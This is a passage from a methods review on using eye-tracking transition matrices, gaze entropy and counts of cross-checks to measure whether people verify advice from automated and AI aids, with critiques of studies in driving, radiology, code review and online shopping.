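Areas that people visit often are therefore also linked often, whether or not they use one to check the other. In the worked record, the gaze can only go to T or R when it leaves A. It arrives at T seven times, leaving out the opening visit, and at R six times. If destinations simply followed these shares, the gaze would go from A to R with a probability of 6/13, or 0.46, compared with the observed 0.57. Out of seven departures, that means 3.2 expected moves to R and four actual ones, a difference of less than one move. (Using 6/20 as the baseline would be a mistake, because it includes arrivals at A, and the gaze can't leave A for A once visits are merged.)

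A shuffling test shows whether such a difference could easily arise by chance. The analyst shuffles the visits, rejects any order in which two identical letters are adjacent, and counts the moves from A to R. After many thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffled records with at least as many of these moves as the real record.

The worked record is short enough to calculate this exactly. There are 38,668 possible orders that begin and end with T, as the real record does. On average, they contain three moves from A to R, and 9,709 of them (25%) contain four or more. The user would have had to go from A to R on at least five of the seven departures from A to pass the usual 5% threshold. Twenty transitions are too few for the test because only seven of them start from A. As a rough guide, a one-sided test needs about 125 departures from A to distinguish a probability of 0.57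 from one of 0.46 with 80% power. At this user's pace, that would take 18 minutes of recording. A study with many participants can shuffle each person's record separately and then combine the results.

The comparison with chance shows whether looks at R tend to come straight after looks at A, but the number of checks has to be counted separately. In the worked record, four of the six arrivals at R came from A, so the user's own checks increased the share of visits to R and therefore raised the baseline. Someone who checks more will tend to raise both the observed A-to-R proportion and the baseline.

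Senders and colleagues expected that a pilot's choice of the next instrument can be close to random while the current one shows a normal reading, but that after a significant deviation the pilot should turn to a related instrument. Checking an alert resembles responding to a deviation, so moves from A to R are most likely to exceed chance just after an alert appears and may not do so at other times.

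### What the Markov assumption leaves out

Researchers often call such a matrix a Markov chain. In a first-order Markov chain, the probability of the next area depends only on the present area:

p(i→j) = P(next area is j, given that the present area is i).

The matrix relates each look only to the one before it. Terminology varies, and Harris and colleagues call this kind of matrix second-order.

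People who check advice probably violate this assumption. After reading a gauge, a user may return to the message to compare the two, and is presumably more likely to do so after coming from the message than after coming from the tracking task. The matrix has one row for R and combines both cases. Compare the worked record with a different one:

T A R A T R T A R T A T A R A R T A T R T

T R A T A R T A R T A T R A T A R T A R T

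Both records have the same matrix. In the first, the user returns to A after two of the four moves from A to R, while in the second the user goes on to T every time. There are 8,925 orders that begin and end with T and share this matrix. A second-order matrix, with a row for each pair of successive areas, would distinguish the two records, but its row for "A, then R" would contain only four observations here. Counting round trips directly requires less data.

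A first-order chain also assumes that the probabilities stay the same throughout the record. Suppose four of the seven visits to A were responses to new messages and the other three were glances at old ones, and the user went to the gauges after every new message but never after an old one. The matrix would still give 0.57, which describes neither situation. Building a separate matrix for the decision windows or dividing A into new and old messages solves this, but both leave fewer moves in each cell.

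### Drivers using automation

More recent studies apply the same method to cars that steer and control their own speed. Gonçalves and colleagues had 29 people drive in a simulator under three conditions. In the manual drive, they controlled the car throughout. Partial automation kept the car in its lane, but the driver had to take over to overtake. With conditional automation, the driver only moved the indicator lever and the car did the overtaking. Each drive included 12 slower vehicles to overtake. The researchers divided the view into the road centre and the areas to its left, right, top and bottom, and split each manoeuvre into the periods before, during and after overtaking. They then compared each row probability with its value in the manual drive.

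With partial automation, drivers moved their gaze between the left and bottom areas more often before overtaking and were less likely to look towards the right-hand mirror. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that drivers were checking the bottom display to see whether the automation was on. With conditional automation, drivers were less likely to return their gaze to the road centre and more likely to go straight from one outer area to another.

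The study is less informative about verification because the bottom area contained both the automation's display and the car's ordinary instruments. A look there could have been at the system's status, which is aid output, or at the speedometer, which is raw data.

Five areas have 20 possible moves between them, so three periods and two comparisons with manual driving make 120 tests. If automation had no effect, about six of these would still be significant at the 5% level, and the paper mentions no correction for this. The two differences it reports for partial automation during overtaking have p-values of 0.033 and 0.034, which is weak evidence among so many tests. Several of the test statistics are also larger than 29 pairs of values could produce, so the tests probably treated overtakes by the same driver as separate observations, which would make the p-values too small. Researchers often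 summarise a matrix by its entropy, partly because it has so many cells.

Schnebelen and colleagues tested whether a driver's gaze can be used to tell if the car is driving itself. They predicted whether each of 24 drives, two per participant, was automated or manual, using either the share of time spent looking at each of 13 areas or the transitions between those areas. Transitions gave much more accurate predictions, with a mean squared error of 0.04 compared with about 0.2 for time shares, although both classified every drive correctly. The comparison somewhat favours transitions, since the model could choose from 169 of them but only 13 time shares. The matrix included self-transitions, and the strongest sign of automated driving was the gaze staying on the automation's display. But drivers looked at that display for an average of only about three seconds in a 17-minute automated drive,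 and about a tenth of a second when driving manually. Transition probabilities for a rarely viewed area are estimated from very few looks, even if they strongly influence the model.

Transitions may also change as people spend longer with a working system. In *Supervisory Gaze Behaviour Under Different Automation Durations in Level 2 Driving* (Chouchane, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 43 drivers supervised an automated car for either 5 or 15 minutes before it asked them to take over. Those in the longer drive moved their gaze from the mirrors back to the road centre less often and reacted more slowly to the request. The researchers interpret this as a gradual weakening of supervision, which is plausible, but drowsiness could also explain both changes. Moreover, drivers look from the mirror back to the road as part of general scanning, without checking anything the car has told them.

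## Computing transition entropy and reading it

Researchers summarise a transition matrix using Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, expressed in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. If something happens nine times out of ten, the entropy is 0.47 bits, lower than for the coin toss because the outcome is easier to predict.

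### The two formulas

Stationary gaze entropy (SGE) depends only on how the looks divide among the areas:

SGE = −Σ π(i) log₂ π(i)

Here π(i) is the share of all visits that go to area i, and the sum runs over all areas. In the 60-second record, T has 8 of the 21 visits, A has 7 and R has 6. The three terms are 0.53, 0.53 and 0.52, so SGE is about 1.58 bits. The highest possible value for three areas is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, so this user's visits are spread almost evenly.

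Gaze transition entropy (GTE) applies the same calculation to each row of the transition matrix and then averages the rows:

GTE = −Σ π(i) Σ p(i→j) log₂ p(i→j)

The inner sum is the entropy of row i, the uncertainty about where the gaze will go when it leaves area i. A move that never occurs adds zero to this sum. The outer sum weights each row's entropy by the share of visits to the corresponding area.

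| Area left | Share of visits | Next area | Row entropy (bits) | Contribution to GTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 8/21 | A 5/7, R 2/7 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| A | 7/21 | R 4/7, T 3/7 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| R | 6/21 | T 4/6, A 2/6 | 0.92 | 0.26 |

The contributions add up to a GTE of about 0.92 bits. Once visits are merged, the gaze can move from each of the three areas to only two others, so the entropy of each row, and therefore their average, is at most 1 bit. Since 0.92 bits is close to that maximum, knowing where the user is looking gives little help in predicting which of the other two areas they will look at next.

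To compare displays with different numbers of areas, researchers often normalise each entropy by dividing it by its maximum, so that it runs from 0 to 1. For K areas, the maximum is log₂ K for SGE and log₂(K−1) for GTE without self-transitions. *Modeling Learner–Technology Interaction Through Multilevel Gaze Transition Dynamics* (Weng, Lu and Yang, 2026) divides GTE by log₂(K−1) for students' gaze during an online biology lesson. The worked record has a normalised SGE of 0.99 and a normalised GTE of 0.92.

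Ellis and Stark had already calculated this kind of conditional entropy from pilots' eye movements. *Saccade Amplitude and Pupil Diameter Information Channels* credits Krzysztof Krejtz's group with formalising the pair of measures, and *Measuring inter- and intra-individual differences in visual scan patterns* credits the group with the first systematic use of them, to compare people looking at works of art. The group computes the entropy from a separate matrix for each person, which gives one number per person that can be used in ordinary statistical tests. Krejtz and colleagues later took the same approach in their study of ways to teach a puzzle.

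### Why entropy does not measure checking

A user who always cycles T A R T A R checks every message against the gauges, while one who always alternates T A T A checks none. Both have a GTE of zero because the current area always determines the next one.

SGE does separate these two users, at 1.58 bits and 1 bit. But a third user who cycles T R A T R A has the same SGE and GTE as the perfect checker, and never goes directly from a message to the gauges. The formulas use the probabilities of the moves but not which areas they connect, so neither entropy would change if the perfect checker looked at a wall clock instead of the gauges after every message.

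Most users fall between always and never checking, and a simple model shows what happens to GTE there. Suppose that T always leads to A, that each look at A leads to R with probability q and otherwise back to T, and that R always leads to T. If each look at A is at a new message, q is the proportion of messages the user checks. GTE follows in four steps:

1. Each round contains one visit to T, one to A and, with probability q, one to R. The average number of visits per round is 2 + q.
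2. The shares of visits are therefore 1/(2+q) for T, 1/(2+q) for A and q/(2+q) for R.
3. Rows T and R have a single destination and an entropy of zero. Row A has the entropy of a yes/no event, H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1−q) log₂(1−q).
4. Only row A contributes to the average, so GTE = H(q)/(2+q).

The same shares give SGE = log₂(2+q) − q log₂(q)/(2+q).

| Proportion of messages checked (q) | GTE (bits) | SGE (bits) |
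|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.58 |

GTE rises to a maximum of 0.41 bits at q = 0.43 and then falls. Someone who checks 90% of messages has less than half the GTE of someone who checks 30%. If a user's GTE dropped from 0.38 to 0.16 bits after a training course, they might have started checking 90% of messages or only 6%, and we could not tell which from GTE alone.

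In this model, SGE rises with checking throughout, since its slope, −2 log₂(q)/(2+q)², is positive until q reaches 1. But the curve flattens early, and going from checking half of the messages to checking all of them adds only 0.06 bits. SGE also rises when looks spread out for any other reason. Suppose a user repeats the sequence T A T R, reading the gauges routinely, but only between messages. Half of the visits go to T and a quarter each to A and R, so SGE is 1.50 bits. This user never looks straight from a message to the gauges, yet has the same SGE as someone who checks 44% of messages in the model.

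That user's GTE is 0.50 bits, higher than any value of q can produce, although the scan repeats exactly every four visits. The first-order matrix records only that T leads to A half the time and to R half the time. If the calculation also used the area visited before T, the entropy would be zero.

De Santis, Toto and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Spatial and Sequential Organization of Gaze During Facial Expression Recognition Tasks* with 27 people judging expressions. They divided each face into upper, central and lower zones. The entropy was 0.537 bits given the current zone and 0.505 given the last two, so the extra history did very little to help predict the next zone. A monitoring task in which people check instruments in a fixed order could easily show a larger drop.

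A real record has uncertainty in every row. In the worked record, only about a third of the GTE comes from row A, and the rest reflects where the gaze goes after the tracking task and after the gauges. Reporting only row A's entropy would not solve the problem, because H(q) equals H(1−q). That row's entropy is 0.99 bits whether the user goes to the gauges after three or four of the seven messages.

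### One record, many values of GTE

Papers use the name GTE for calculations that give very different numbers. All the values below come from the worked record. For calculations that use viewing time, each visit lasts 5.5 seconds at T, 1 second at A and 1.5 seconds at R, and the visits total 60 seconds.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Merged visits, in bits | 0.92 |
| Merged visits, divided by log₂ 3 | 0.58 |
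| Merged visits, rows weighted by viewing time | 0.89 bits |
| Self-transitions kept, three fixations per visit | 1.20 bits |
| Self-transitions kept, 30 samples a second | 0.09 bits |
| The same, with every visit twice as long | 0.05 bits |
| Each move as a share of all moves, in bits | 2.50 |

Self-transitions, where consecutive samples fall in the same area, have the largest effect on gaze transition entropy (GTE). At 30 samples a second, they make the next area so easy to predict that GTE is close to zero and depends mostly on how long the looks last. A user who read everything in the same order at half the speed would have a GTE of 0.05 bits instead of 0.09.

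In *Random Gazes, Telling Eyes*, De Bruyne, De Leersnijder and colleagues (2024) use the fixation sequence A A A B C D to illustrate the problem. With self-transitions, what follows A is uncertain, but once the repeated looks at A are merged, the sequence is fully predictable. They computed GTE both ways for six people who assembled cables at a workbench with 34 areas. Over whole assemblies, GTE ranged from 0.285 to 0.489 with self-transitions and from 0.520 to 0.590 without them.

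Self-transitions also account for much of the low entropy that De Santis and colleagues found for faces. After a fixation on the central zone, the next fixation was in the same zone 92% of the time. Cui and colleagues probably kept self-transitions too, since they report the probability that the gaze left the tracking task, which would always be 1 in a merged record. Their average GTE of around 0.2 is therefore not evidence that their participants scanned more regularly than the user in the worked record.

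The choice of divisor matters most when there are few areas. De Bruyne and colleagues used logarithms to the base of the number of areas, which is equivalent to dividing by log₂ K, even after removing self-transitions. With 34 areas, this changes GTE by less than 1%. With three areas and no self-transitions, it limits GTE to 0.63, so a completely random scan would look fairly orderly.

Papers also differ in the weights they use. *Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance*, a study of error detection in a cockpit, weights each area by its share of visits. *The effects of task difficulty on gaze behaviour during landing* uses its share of fixations, and *Action capability constrains visuo‐motor complexity during planning and performance in on‐sight climbing* uses its share of viewing time. *Strategic Gaze* (Cao and Sweetser, 2026), a card-game experiment, uses the long-run shares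 calculated from the transition matrix. For the worked record, these shares are 7/20, 7/20 and 6/20, and using them leaves both entropies unchanged to two decimal places.

Weighting by viewing time has little effect on this record's GTE, but it reduces SGE from 1.58 to 1.10 bits because the long looks at T take up 73% of the minute. Lee and Jung (2026), in *Structural Coupling Between Shannon Entropy and Dwell-Time Entropy*, compared count-based and time-based versions of SGE in two tasks. The correlation was 0.84 when 10 design students looked at pictures of cars and 0.89 when 20 students without professional nuclear knowledge monitored simulated reactor accidents. Lee and Jung note that part of this agreement is mathematical, since every extra fixation on an area also adds viewing time to it. Even highly correlated versions aren't interchangeable, because they can rank people in the same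 order while differing by half a bit for each person. The gap will be widest in tasks where one area attracts a few long looks and the others many short ones.

The last row of the table shows a different quantity. *Metacognitive monitoring and metacognitive strategies of gifted and average children* divides every count by the total number of moves and takes the entropy of all the cells together. The result combines uncertainty about where a move starts with uncertainty about where it ends, so it is roughly the sum of SGE and GTE. The perfect checker who cycles T A R would score 1.58 bits on this measure, compared with zero on GTE.

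Redrawing the areas also changes GTE. Suppose the perfect checker has four gauges and each message concerns one of them, with all four equally likely. If the gauges share one area, GTE is zero. If each has its own area, the gaze has four equally likely destinations after A, so row A has an entropy of 2 bits. Row A accounts for a third of the visits, so GTE is 0.67 bits. The user still looks at the right gauge every time, and the entropy comes entirely from variation in which gauge the messages concern.

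### Short records make a scan look regular

Entropy estimates from small samples are too low on average. If a user chooses between R and T at random with equal probability after each message, row A has a true entropy of 1 bit. Seven departures cannot split evenly, and the split will often be 5 to 2 or 6 to 1, so the estimated entropy averages 0.89 bits. With three departures the average is 0.69 bits, and with one the estimate is always zero, because a single move looks perfectly predictable.

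The simplest remedy is the Miller–Madow correction, a standard adjustment that adds

(m − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

to each row, where m is the number of destinations that occurred and N is the number of departures. For a row with two destinations and seven departures, this comes to 0.10 bits, close to the true average shortfall of 0.11. To bring it below 0.01, a row needs more than 70 departures.

The correction is right only on average. For the worked record, it raises GTE from 0.92 to 1.03 bits, which is above the 1-bit maximum for three areas with no self-transitions. Twenty transitions are therefore too few to distinguish this user's scan from a random one.

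Sánchez Pacheco, Nolte and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the first glance*, used the Chao–Shen estimator, which adjusts for possible moves that did not occur in the sample. It first uses the number of moves that occurred only once to estimate how much of the true distribution the sample covers, and shrinks the observed probabilities accordingly. It then gives extra weight to rare moves, since a sample could easily have missed them. Applied row by row, it gives a GTE of 0.96 bits for the worked record.

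A minimum record length offers less protection than it might seem to. Weng and colleagues calculated GTE only for slides on which a student made at least ten transitions. Their slides had about five marked areas each, plus one for looks elsewhere, so ten transitions average fewer than two departures per row of the transition matrix. De Bruyne and colleagues dropped assembly steps with fewer than ten fixations, but their 34 areas allow 1,122 different moves from one area to another.

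Some researchers use a grid instead of meaningful areas, which makes the shortage worse. According to *Eye Gaze Entropy Reflects Individual Experience in the Context of Driving*, a finer grid leaves more cells and rows with no observations and makes the estimates unstable. In *Social wayfinding in virtual reality*, the grid had 216 cells and therefore 46,440 possible moves between them, but each estimate came from 80 frames of recording, which allow at most 79 transitions. The researchers could not obtain meaningful values for several participants who kept their gaze still before setting off.

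*Predicting Webpage Aesthetics with Heatmap Entropy* (2018) used 11 areas and three seconds of viewing, and found a correlation of only 0.16 between transition entropy and ratings of a page's appearance. This may mean that the two are unrelated, but three seconds of gaze data was very unlikely to reveal a relationship even if one existed.

The bias is a particular problem when conditions differ in their number of transitions. If a harder tracking task makes people look around half as often, their estimated GTE will fall even if they choose where to look next in the same way. Researchers can guard against this by cutting the records to an equal number of transitions before comparing them, or by shuffling each record to estimate the entropy of a random scan of that length.

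### Long stays, looks elsewhere and live calculation

A user who watches the tracking task for a whole minute makes no transitions, so the matrix has no rows to average. Depending on the software, the result may be a missing value or a GTE of zero. A zero would group this user with the user who checks every message. It is better to treat such records as missing for GTE and to report how many there were, since they may be concentrated in one condition.

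Looks outside all the areas cause a similar difficulty. If the analyst counts them as a separate area, the maximum entropy for the worked display rises from 1 bit to log₂ 3 bits, even if people rarely look there. Weng and colleagues included such an area when they calculated entropy but excluded it when they calculated the proportion of marked areas a student had viewed.

Both problems become common when software computes GTE live from the most recent stretch of gaze, because a short stretch often contains only one long look at a marked area, or no look at any. *Real-time gaze transition entropy* (2018) describes an early algorithm that updates the entropy over a moving window and tests after each update whether the Markov assumption still holds. *Real-Time 2nd-Order Gaze Metrics* (Duchowski, Krejtz and Krejtz, 2024) adds corrections for gaze that stays in one area for a long time and for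 gaze outside every area. The results still depend on the length of the window. A long window smooths out the moments just after an alert, which matter most for verification, while a short one contains too few transitions.

Areas fixed to a screen stop working when a person wearing an eye tracker turns away from it. Krejtz, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Mobile Transition Matrix Entropy Based on Eye and Head Movements*, place an imaginary sphere around the wearer, divide it into plates of equal size and correct the gaze position for head and body movements. In a group task about climate change, transition entropy differed between phases of collaboration and between collaborating and watching a video. However, each plate represents a direction in space, so one plate may contain both the aid's message and the gauges. To study checking, a researcher would still have to identify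 which object the wearer was looking at.

### How stable are the published findings?

The multimedia study by Krejtz and colleagues shows how hard it can be to interpret a difference in entropy. The 43 students in the final sample read a description of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle beside a static illustration, an animation or a simulation they could operate. Average entropy was 0.38 with the simulation and 0.49 with the illustration, and the researchers concluded that the simulation encouraged students to inspect the page in a more organised way.

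But the students who had the simulation also made fewer fixations, averaging 24.4 compared with 38.7 for those who had the illustration. The researchers used the uncorrected estimate, with separate areas for eight lines of text, the visual aid and the white space. With so few fixations for a matrix of that size, the estimated entropy would tend to be lower for the simulation even if both groups had scanned in the same way. The conclusion may still be right, but it needs a comparison of records with equal numbers of fixations.

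The original art-viewing results are also fragile. According to Weng and colleagues, Krejtz's group tentatively linked low GTE combined with high SGE to curiosity, and found that both were high when viewers recognised a painting. The group divided the pictures using grids of six different sizes, and the difference in GTE between viewers who did and did not recognise the painting was significant for only one size. If there were no real difference, six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 26% of the time. The chance is lower here because the tests used the same eye movements, but a result that depends on the grid is weak evidence of a general relationship.

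A later experiment failed to reproduce the recognition result. Its 32 participants looked at distorted images of famous artworks and landmarks, and the researchers expected entropy to differ between those who recognised an image and those who did not. Their analysis of the *Mona Lisa* did not match the original finding, and they could not use that finding to validate a real-time version of GTE as they had hoped. The failure does not decisively refute the original finding, because participants saw different sets of images, the analysis covered only one picture and the researchers still planned to revise their software. But this work is not settled support for treating GTE as a sign of a mental state such as recognition or curiosity.

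### What entropy is good for

GTE can be useful for describing how regular a scan is. De Bruyne and colleagues had each of six people assemble the cables twice, and median GTE fell from 0.378 to 0.327. The p-value was 0.016, the lowest that a one-sided test on six people can give, so GTE must have fallen for all six. They probably settled into a more orderly sequence, although the second assembly may also have been quicker and left a different number of fixations to analyse.

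Gaze can move between areas often and still have a low GTE, if the transitions are regular. Of the seven students that Weng and colleagues recorded, the one who switched areas most often, 3.48 times a second, had the lowest GTE. That rate is close to one switch per fixation, so some of the switches may have been the recorded gaze flickering across the border between two neighbouring areas. If A and R were neighbours, the same flicker would be recorded as A R A R, which has a GTE of zero and shows a look at the gauges after every look at the message.

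Whether a regular scan is a good one depends on the task. Cao and Sweetser recorded 32 people playing the card game, and the winners' transitions were more dispersed. Sánchez Pacheco and colleagues had 53 people explore a virtual city and found that higher GTE went with better memory of where buildings were. Lee and Jung cite earlier work in which operators who better understood a reactor accident had lower entropy. Card players and explorers benefit from looking around more, while an operator who knows which readings identify a fault has little reason to look elsewhere.

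GTE is most informative when read alongside the row probability from A to R. If a user's GTE falls over several sessions while that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the user has probably settled into a routine of checking. If GTE falls similarly but the probability drops from 0.5 to 0.1, this suggests a routine of pressing the button straight away.

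## Counting cross-checks directly

Entropy describes a whole scan, but researchers studying verification usually want to know whether the user looked at the raw data before acting on the advice. To count these looks directly, they need the gaze record, the time each piece of advice appeared, and the time the user responded to it.

Suppose five messages appear during the 60-second record, and the user looks at each one immediately. As before, visits last 5.5 seconds at T, 1 second at A and 1.5 seconds at R. The record then contains five decision windows, with other looks between them.

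| Message | Looks before the response | A–R switches | Round trips | Delay to first look at R | Dwell on R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A R A | 2 | 1 | 1 s | 1.5 s |
| 2 | A R | 1 | 0 | 1 s | 1.5 s |
| 3 | A | 0 | 0 | no look | 0 s |
| 4 | A R A R | 3 | 1 | 1 s | 3 s |
| 5 | A T R | 0 | 0 | 6.5 s | 1.5 s |

Researchers use six measures of this kind:

- A–R switches = moves from A to R + moves from R to A. Here there are six.
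- Round trips = the number of times the sequence A R A occurs. Here there are two.
- Share of outputs checked = outputs with at least one look at R in the decision window / all outputs. Here it is 4/5, or 80%.
- Gaze coverage = coverage calculated from looks instead of clicks.
- Delay = time of the first look at R − time at which the output appeared.
- Dwell on R = total length of the visits to R between the output's appearance and the response.

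A switch count is often about twice the number of looks at the raw data. Round trips are better evidence of a comparison, because the user went back to the message after reading the gauges. But counting round trips leaves out the check on message 2, where the user read the gauges and responded without looking back. The count also depends on the layout. If the button for accepting the advice is beside the message, the user has to look at A again to press it, and every check becomes a round trip.

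The delay averages 2.4 seconds over the four messages that the user checked. If the user had also skipped the gauges on message 5, the average would have fallen to 1 second, and a less careful user would have seemed quicker to check. A study that reports the delay should therefore also report the share of outputs checked.

### Choosing the denominator

The six switches can be reported as 6 per minute, 30% of transitions, or 1.2 per message. Changing the aid or the task can raise one of these figures and lower another.

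The number of cross-checks per minute rises with the number of outputs, even if the user checks each one the same way as before. It helps estimate how much of the user's time goes to checking, but it is a poor measure of how careful the user is.

A rate per message corrects for this but doesn't show how the checks are distributed. In the example, half of the switches concern message 4, while two messages have none. Another user could also average 1.2 by making two switches on one message and one on each of the other four, and would have looked at the gauges for every message. The rate also leaves out unprompted looks at R, such as the glance between messages 1 and 2.

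The share of transitions that are cross-checks depends on what else the user looks at and on what the researcher counts as a transition. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) studied 14 people who checked answers from AI agents that had searched the web. The ordinary interface showed the agent's answer, links to its sources and a log of its steps. The alternative also showed the live pages the agent had relied on, with its search filters still applied. Two researchers coded participants' activity from screen recordings, without eye tracking. Moves between the answer and an external browser made up 39.0% of all transitions with the ordinary interface and 9.6% with the alternative.

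People with the alternative interface could see the evidence without opening a browser, so finishing without leaving the interface, as they did in half of the trials, does not mean they didn't check. Their accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for the ordinary interface, a difference that was not significant. A count of cross-checks has to include every place where the user can see the raw data. Otherwise, a display that puts the data closer to the advice will appear to discourage checking.

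The denominator in this study also counted the start and end of each trial as transitions. The published percentages imply about 270 transitions in the 42 trials with the ordinary interface, including 84 starts and ends. Without those 84, the share of moves between answer and browser would be about 57% instead of 39%. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the shares only from trials that ended in a correct answer, so the shares don't show how people moved between answer and evidence when they answered incorrectly.

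### Indirect, repeated and late looks

In the example, the user read message 5, spent 5.5 seconds on the tracking task and then looked at the gauges before responding. The user checked the message, but their gaze did not move directly from A to R. People with a demanding competing task may often check in this way, so a switch count would underestimate their checking. The share of outputs checked includes such cases because any look at R within the window counts.

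The drawback is that some of those looks will be routine. A researcher can estimate how many by choosing moments when no message was present, marking out windows of the same lengths and finding the share that contain a look at R. Call this share g. If users deliberately check a proportion c of messages, and routine glances fall into the remaining windows at the usual rate, the observed share is c + (1 − c)g. It follows that

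c = (observed share − g) / (1 − g).

If the observed share is 80% and g is 25%, c is 73%. The correction assumes that people keep scanning as usual while a message is waiting, which may not be true if the message holds their attention.

Repeated switches are harder to interpret. The sequence A R A R might be one comparison, in which the user forgot the wording of the message and reread it, or two comparisons, each with a different gauge. Separate areas for the gauges would help to distinguish these, although a user can also look twice at one gauge to see whether it is changing. One participant in Zhang and colleagues' study kept returning to the agent's log between visits to web pages to repeat its sorting and filtering steps one at a time, so each return belonged to a different small check. With a long message and a single gauge, the same number of returns could mean only that the message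 was hard to remember.

For this reason, the number of switches should not be used as a count of checks. Counting each output once, as checked or unchecked, avoids the problem. The number of switches can then measure how much a person looked back and forth during a check.

The share of outputs checked also depends on when the user responds. If the user had answered message 5 during the look at the tracking task, the look at R would have fallen outside the decision window. The share would have dropped from 80% to 60%, while the switch count for the whole record would still have been 6. Late looks are worth recording because they may let the user notice and reverse a mistake, but they should be counted separately.

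### Coverage from gaze

Calculating coverage from gaze requires the list of necessary evidence described earlier and a rule for when a look at an item counts. Studies usually require at least one fixation on the item, but they set different minimum durations for a fixation. The dental study described below used 60 milliseconds, the shopping experiment used 80, and the code-review study required more than 200. Suppose a diagnosis requires three gauges, and a user looks at two of them for 300 milliseconds each and at the third for 150. Coverage is 1 under either of the shorter limits but 2/3 under the longest. A pilot test in which people report a reading after brief looks of different lengths would be a better basis for the limit than the software's default.

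Images have no separate items to list, so researchers measure how much of the relevant region the gaze has covered. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of radiologists reading chest X-rays with and without computer-aided detection, included coverage of the lung fields among its measures. Such measures generally treat each fixation as covering a circle, because people see some detail around the point they look at. The result depends heavily on the circle's size. In a region 20 centimetres square, 40 fixations can cover at most 31% of the area if the radius is 1 centimetre, but nearly all of it if the radius is 2 centimetres. Coverage figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same radius in degrees of visual angle.

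### Chest X-rays and code review

A recent radiology experiment comes close to a true count of cross-checks. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 medical students and doctors whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each participant judged 24 images, each shown beside an AI recommendation, which was wrong for six of them. Half of the participants could open a card that listed which part of the image to inspect and which signs to look for, but gave no further verdict. The researchers counted gaze moves in either direction between the recommendation and the X-ray, from when the recommendation appeared until the participant submitted an answer.

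When the recommendation was wrong, participants with access to the card averaged 8.52 switches, 41% more than the 6.04 averaged by those without it. They also took longer to answer, so the difference in switches per second was smaller, at 20% (1.09 compared with 0.91). One of the study's main conclusions depends on which measure is used. The card increased the number of switches more for wrong recommendations than for correct ones (p = 0.004), but its effect on switches per second did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.236).

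The measure captures checking fairly well, because the advice and the image were in separate areas and the count stopped at the response. But participants had to look at the X-ray to make their own diagnosis, so some of the switches would have occurred even if they had ignored the AI's recommendation. The share of recommendations followed by a look at the X-ray would be of little use here, since it would probably be close to 100% for everyone. The card may also have led to an undercount, because participants who looked at it between the recommendation and the X-ray made no direct switch.

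More switching was associated with only slightly better decisions. Participants with the card rejected 56.5% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51.2% for those without it. Han and colleagues do not treat this as evidence of better performance, and they caution that frequent switching may reflect uncertainty, a difficult image or a demanding interface.

The same experiment shows that a log of actions can miss many checks when the raw data are in plain view. The software recorded whether participants zoomed in on the X-ray or inspected part of it closely. In trials with a wrong recommendation, participants without the card averaged six gaze switches, but they zoomed in or inspected closely in only about 29% of those trials, as calculated from the published percentages. Judged by the log alone, they would seem not to have checked the recommendation in most of these trials.

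Recent evidence from code review is more about how people read the aid's output than whether they compare it with anything. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 software practitioners review four files of Python code. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an AI tool and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others. The label made participants look at a passage for longer, by about 5 seconds for one that normally took 15 and by 15 seconds (60%) for a more complex one. The length of their eye movements within the passages did not change, which the researchers took to mean that the review was no more thorough.

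Neither result is a count of cross-checks, because both concern how people read A. The closest evidence comes from participants who treated the prompt as a requirement and looked back and forth between it and the code. Khojah and colleagues describe this pattern but do not count the moves. A count would help show whether reviewers checked that the code did what the prompt asked. It could not be compared with a count for the unlabelled passages, which had no prompt, and it would not capture a search for faults that the prompt gave no reason to expect, such as a security risk.

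### Counts that mostly capture interface use

*When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026) reports an experiment in which 72 people shopped in a mock online store with a chat assistant. In some tasks the assistant only made recommendations. In others it put products in the cart and chose the delivery option itself, and participants could undo these actions. One group saw only brief statements from the assistant, while the other also saw a preview of each action and a reason for it. The measure of verification was the number of gaze moves between the chat and the controls for the cart, coupons and delivery.

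When the assistant only made recommendations, participants who saw previews and reasons made about 11% fewer of these moves, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When it acted for them, they made about 30% fewer. They also looked at the updated cart or controls a third of a second sooner after the assistant acted. The article interprets this as more streamlined verification, but fewer moves could also mean less checking, and a quicker first look does not rule that out.

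The verification count captures interface use when the assistant only recommended products, and a check on the assistant's actions when it acted for participants. In the first condition, participants had to look at the controls to add a product to the cart, so even someone who accepted every recommendation without question would have made switches. In the second, participants could look at the cart to confirm that the assistant had done what it said, but the cart would not show whether the product was a good choice. The raw data for judging that were the prices, ratings and delivery times in the product area, and the count left out gaze moves to that area.

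An assistant that acts first also requires a different decision window. The user looks at the cart only after the assistant has acted but can still reverse the action, so the window should last until the user confirms the order or can no longer undo the action.

*Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems* (Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues, 2024) raises a different problem, because the advice lay on top of the evidence. The study recorded 22 dentists examining X-rays for tooth decay. For half of the images, the dentists could switch on an AI system that coloured suspicious areas on the X-ray and listed its findings in a panel to the right. They had it on for about 24% of their viewing time, and on average first switched it on 44% of the way through an examination.

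With the AI available, gaze switched 912 times from the list of findings to the X-ray and 896 times in the other direction. Without it, the counts were 131 and 127. These totals come from 179 recordings with the AI and 170 without, or about 10.1 and 1.5 switches per recording. The panel contained no findings when the AI was unavailable, so the switches in those recordings could not have been checks of its advice. Some may have been idle glances, but the analysis could also have created switches. It extended each area by 3 degrees of visual angle, about 3.7 centimetres at the viewing distance of 70 centimetres, and counted a fixation in the overlap between two areas as a look at both.

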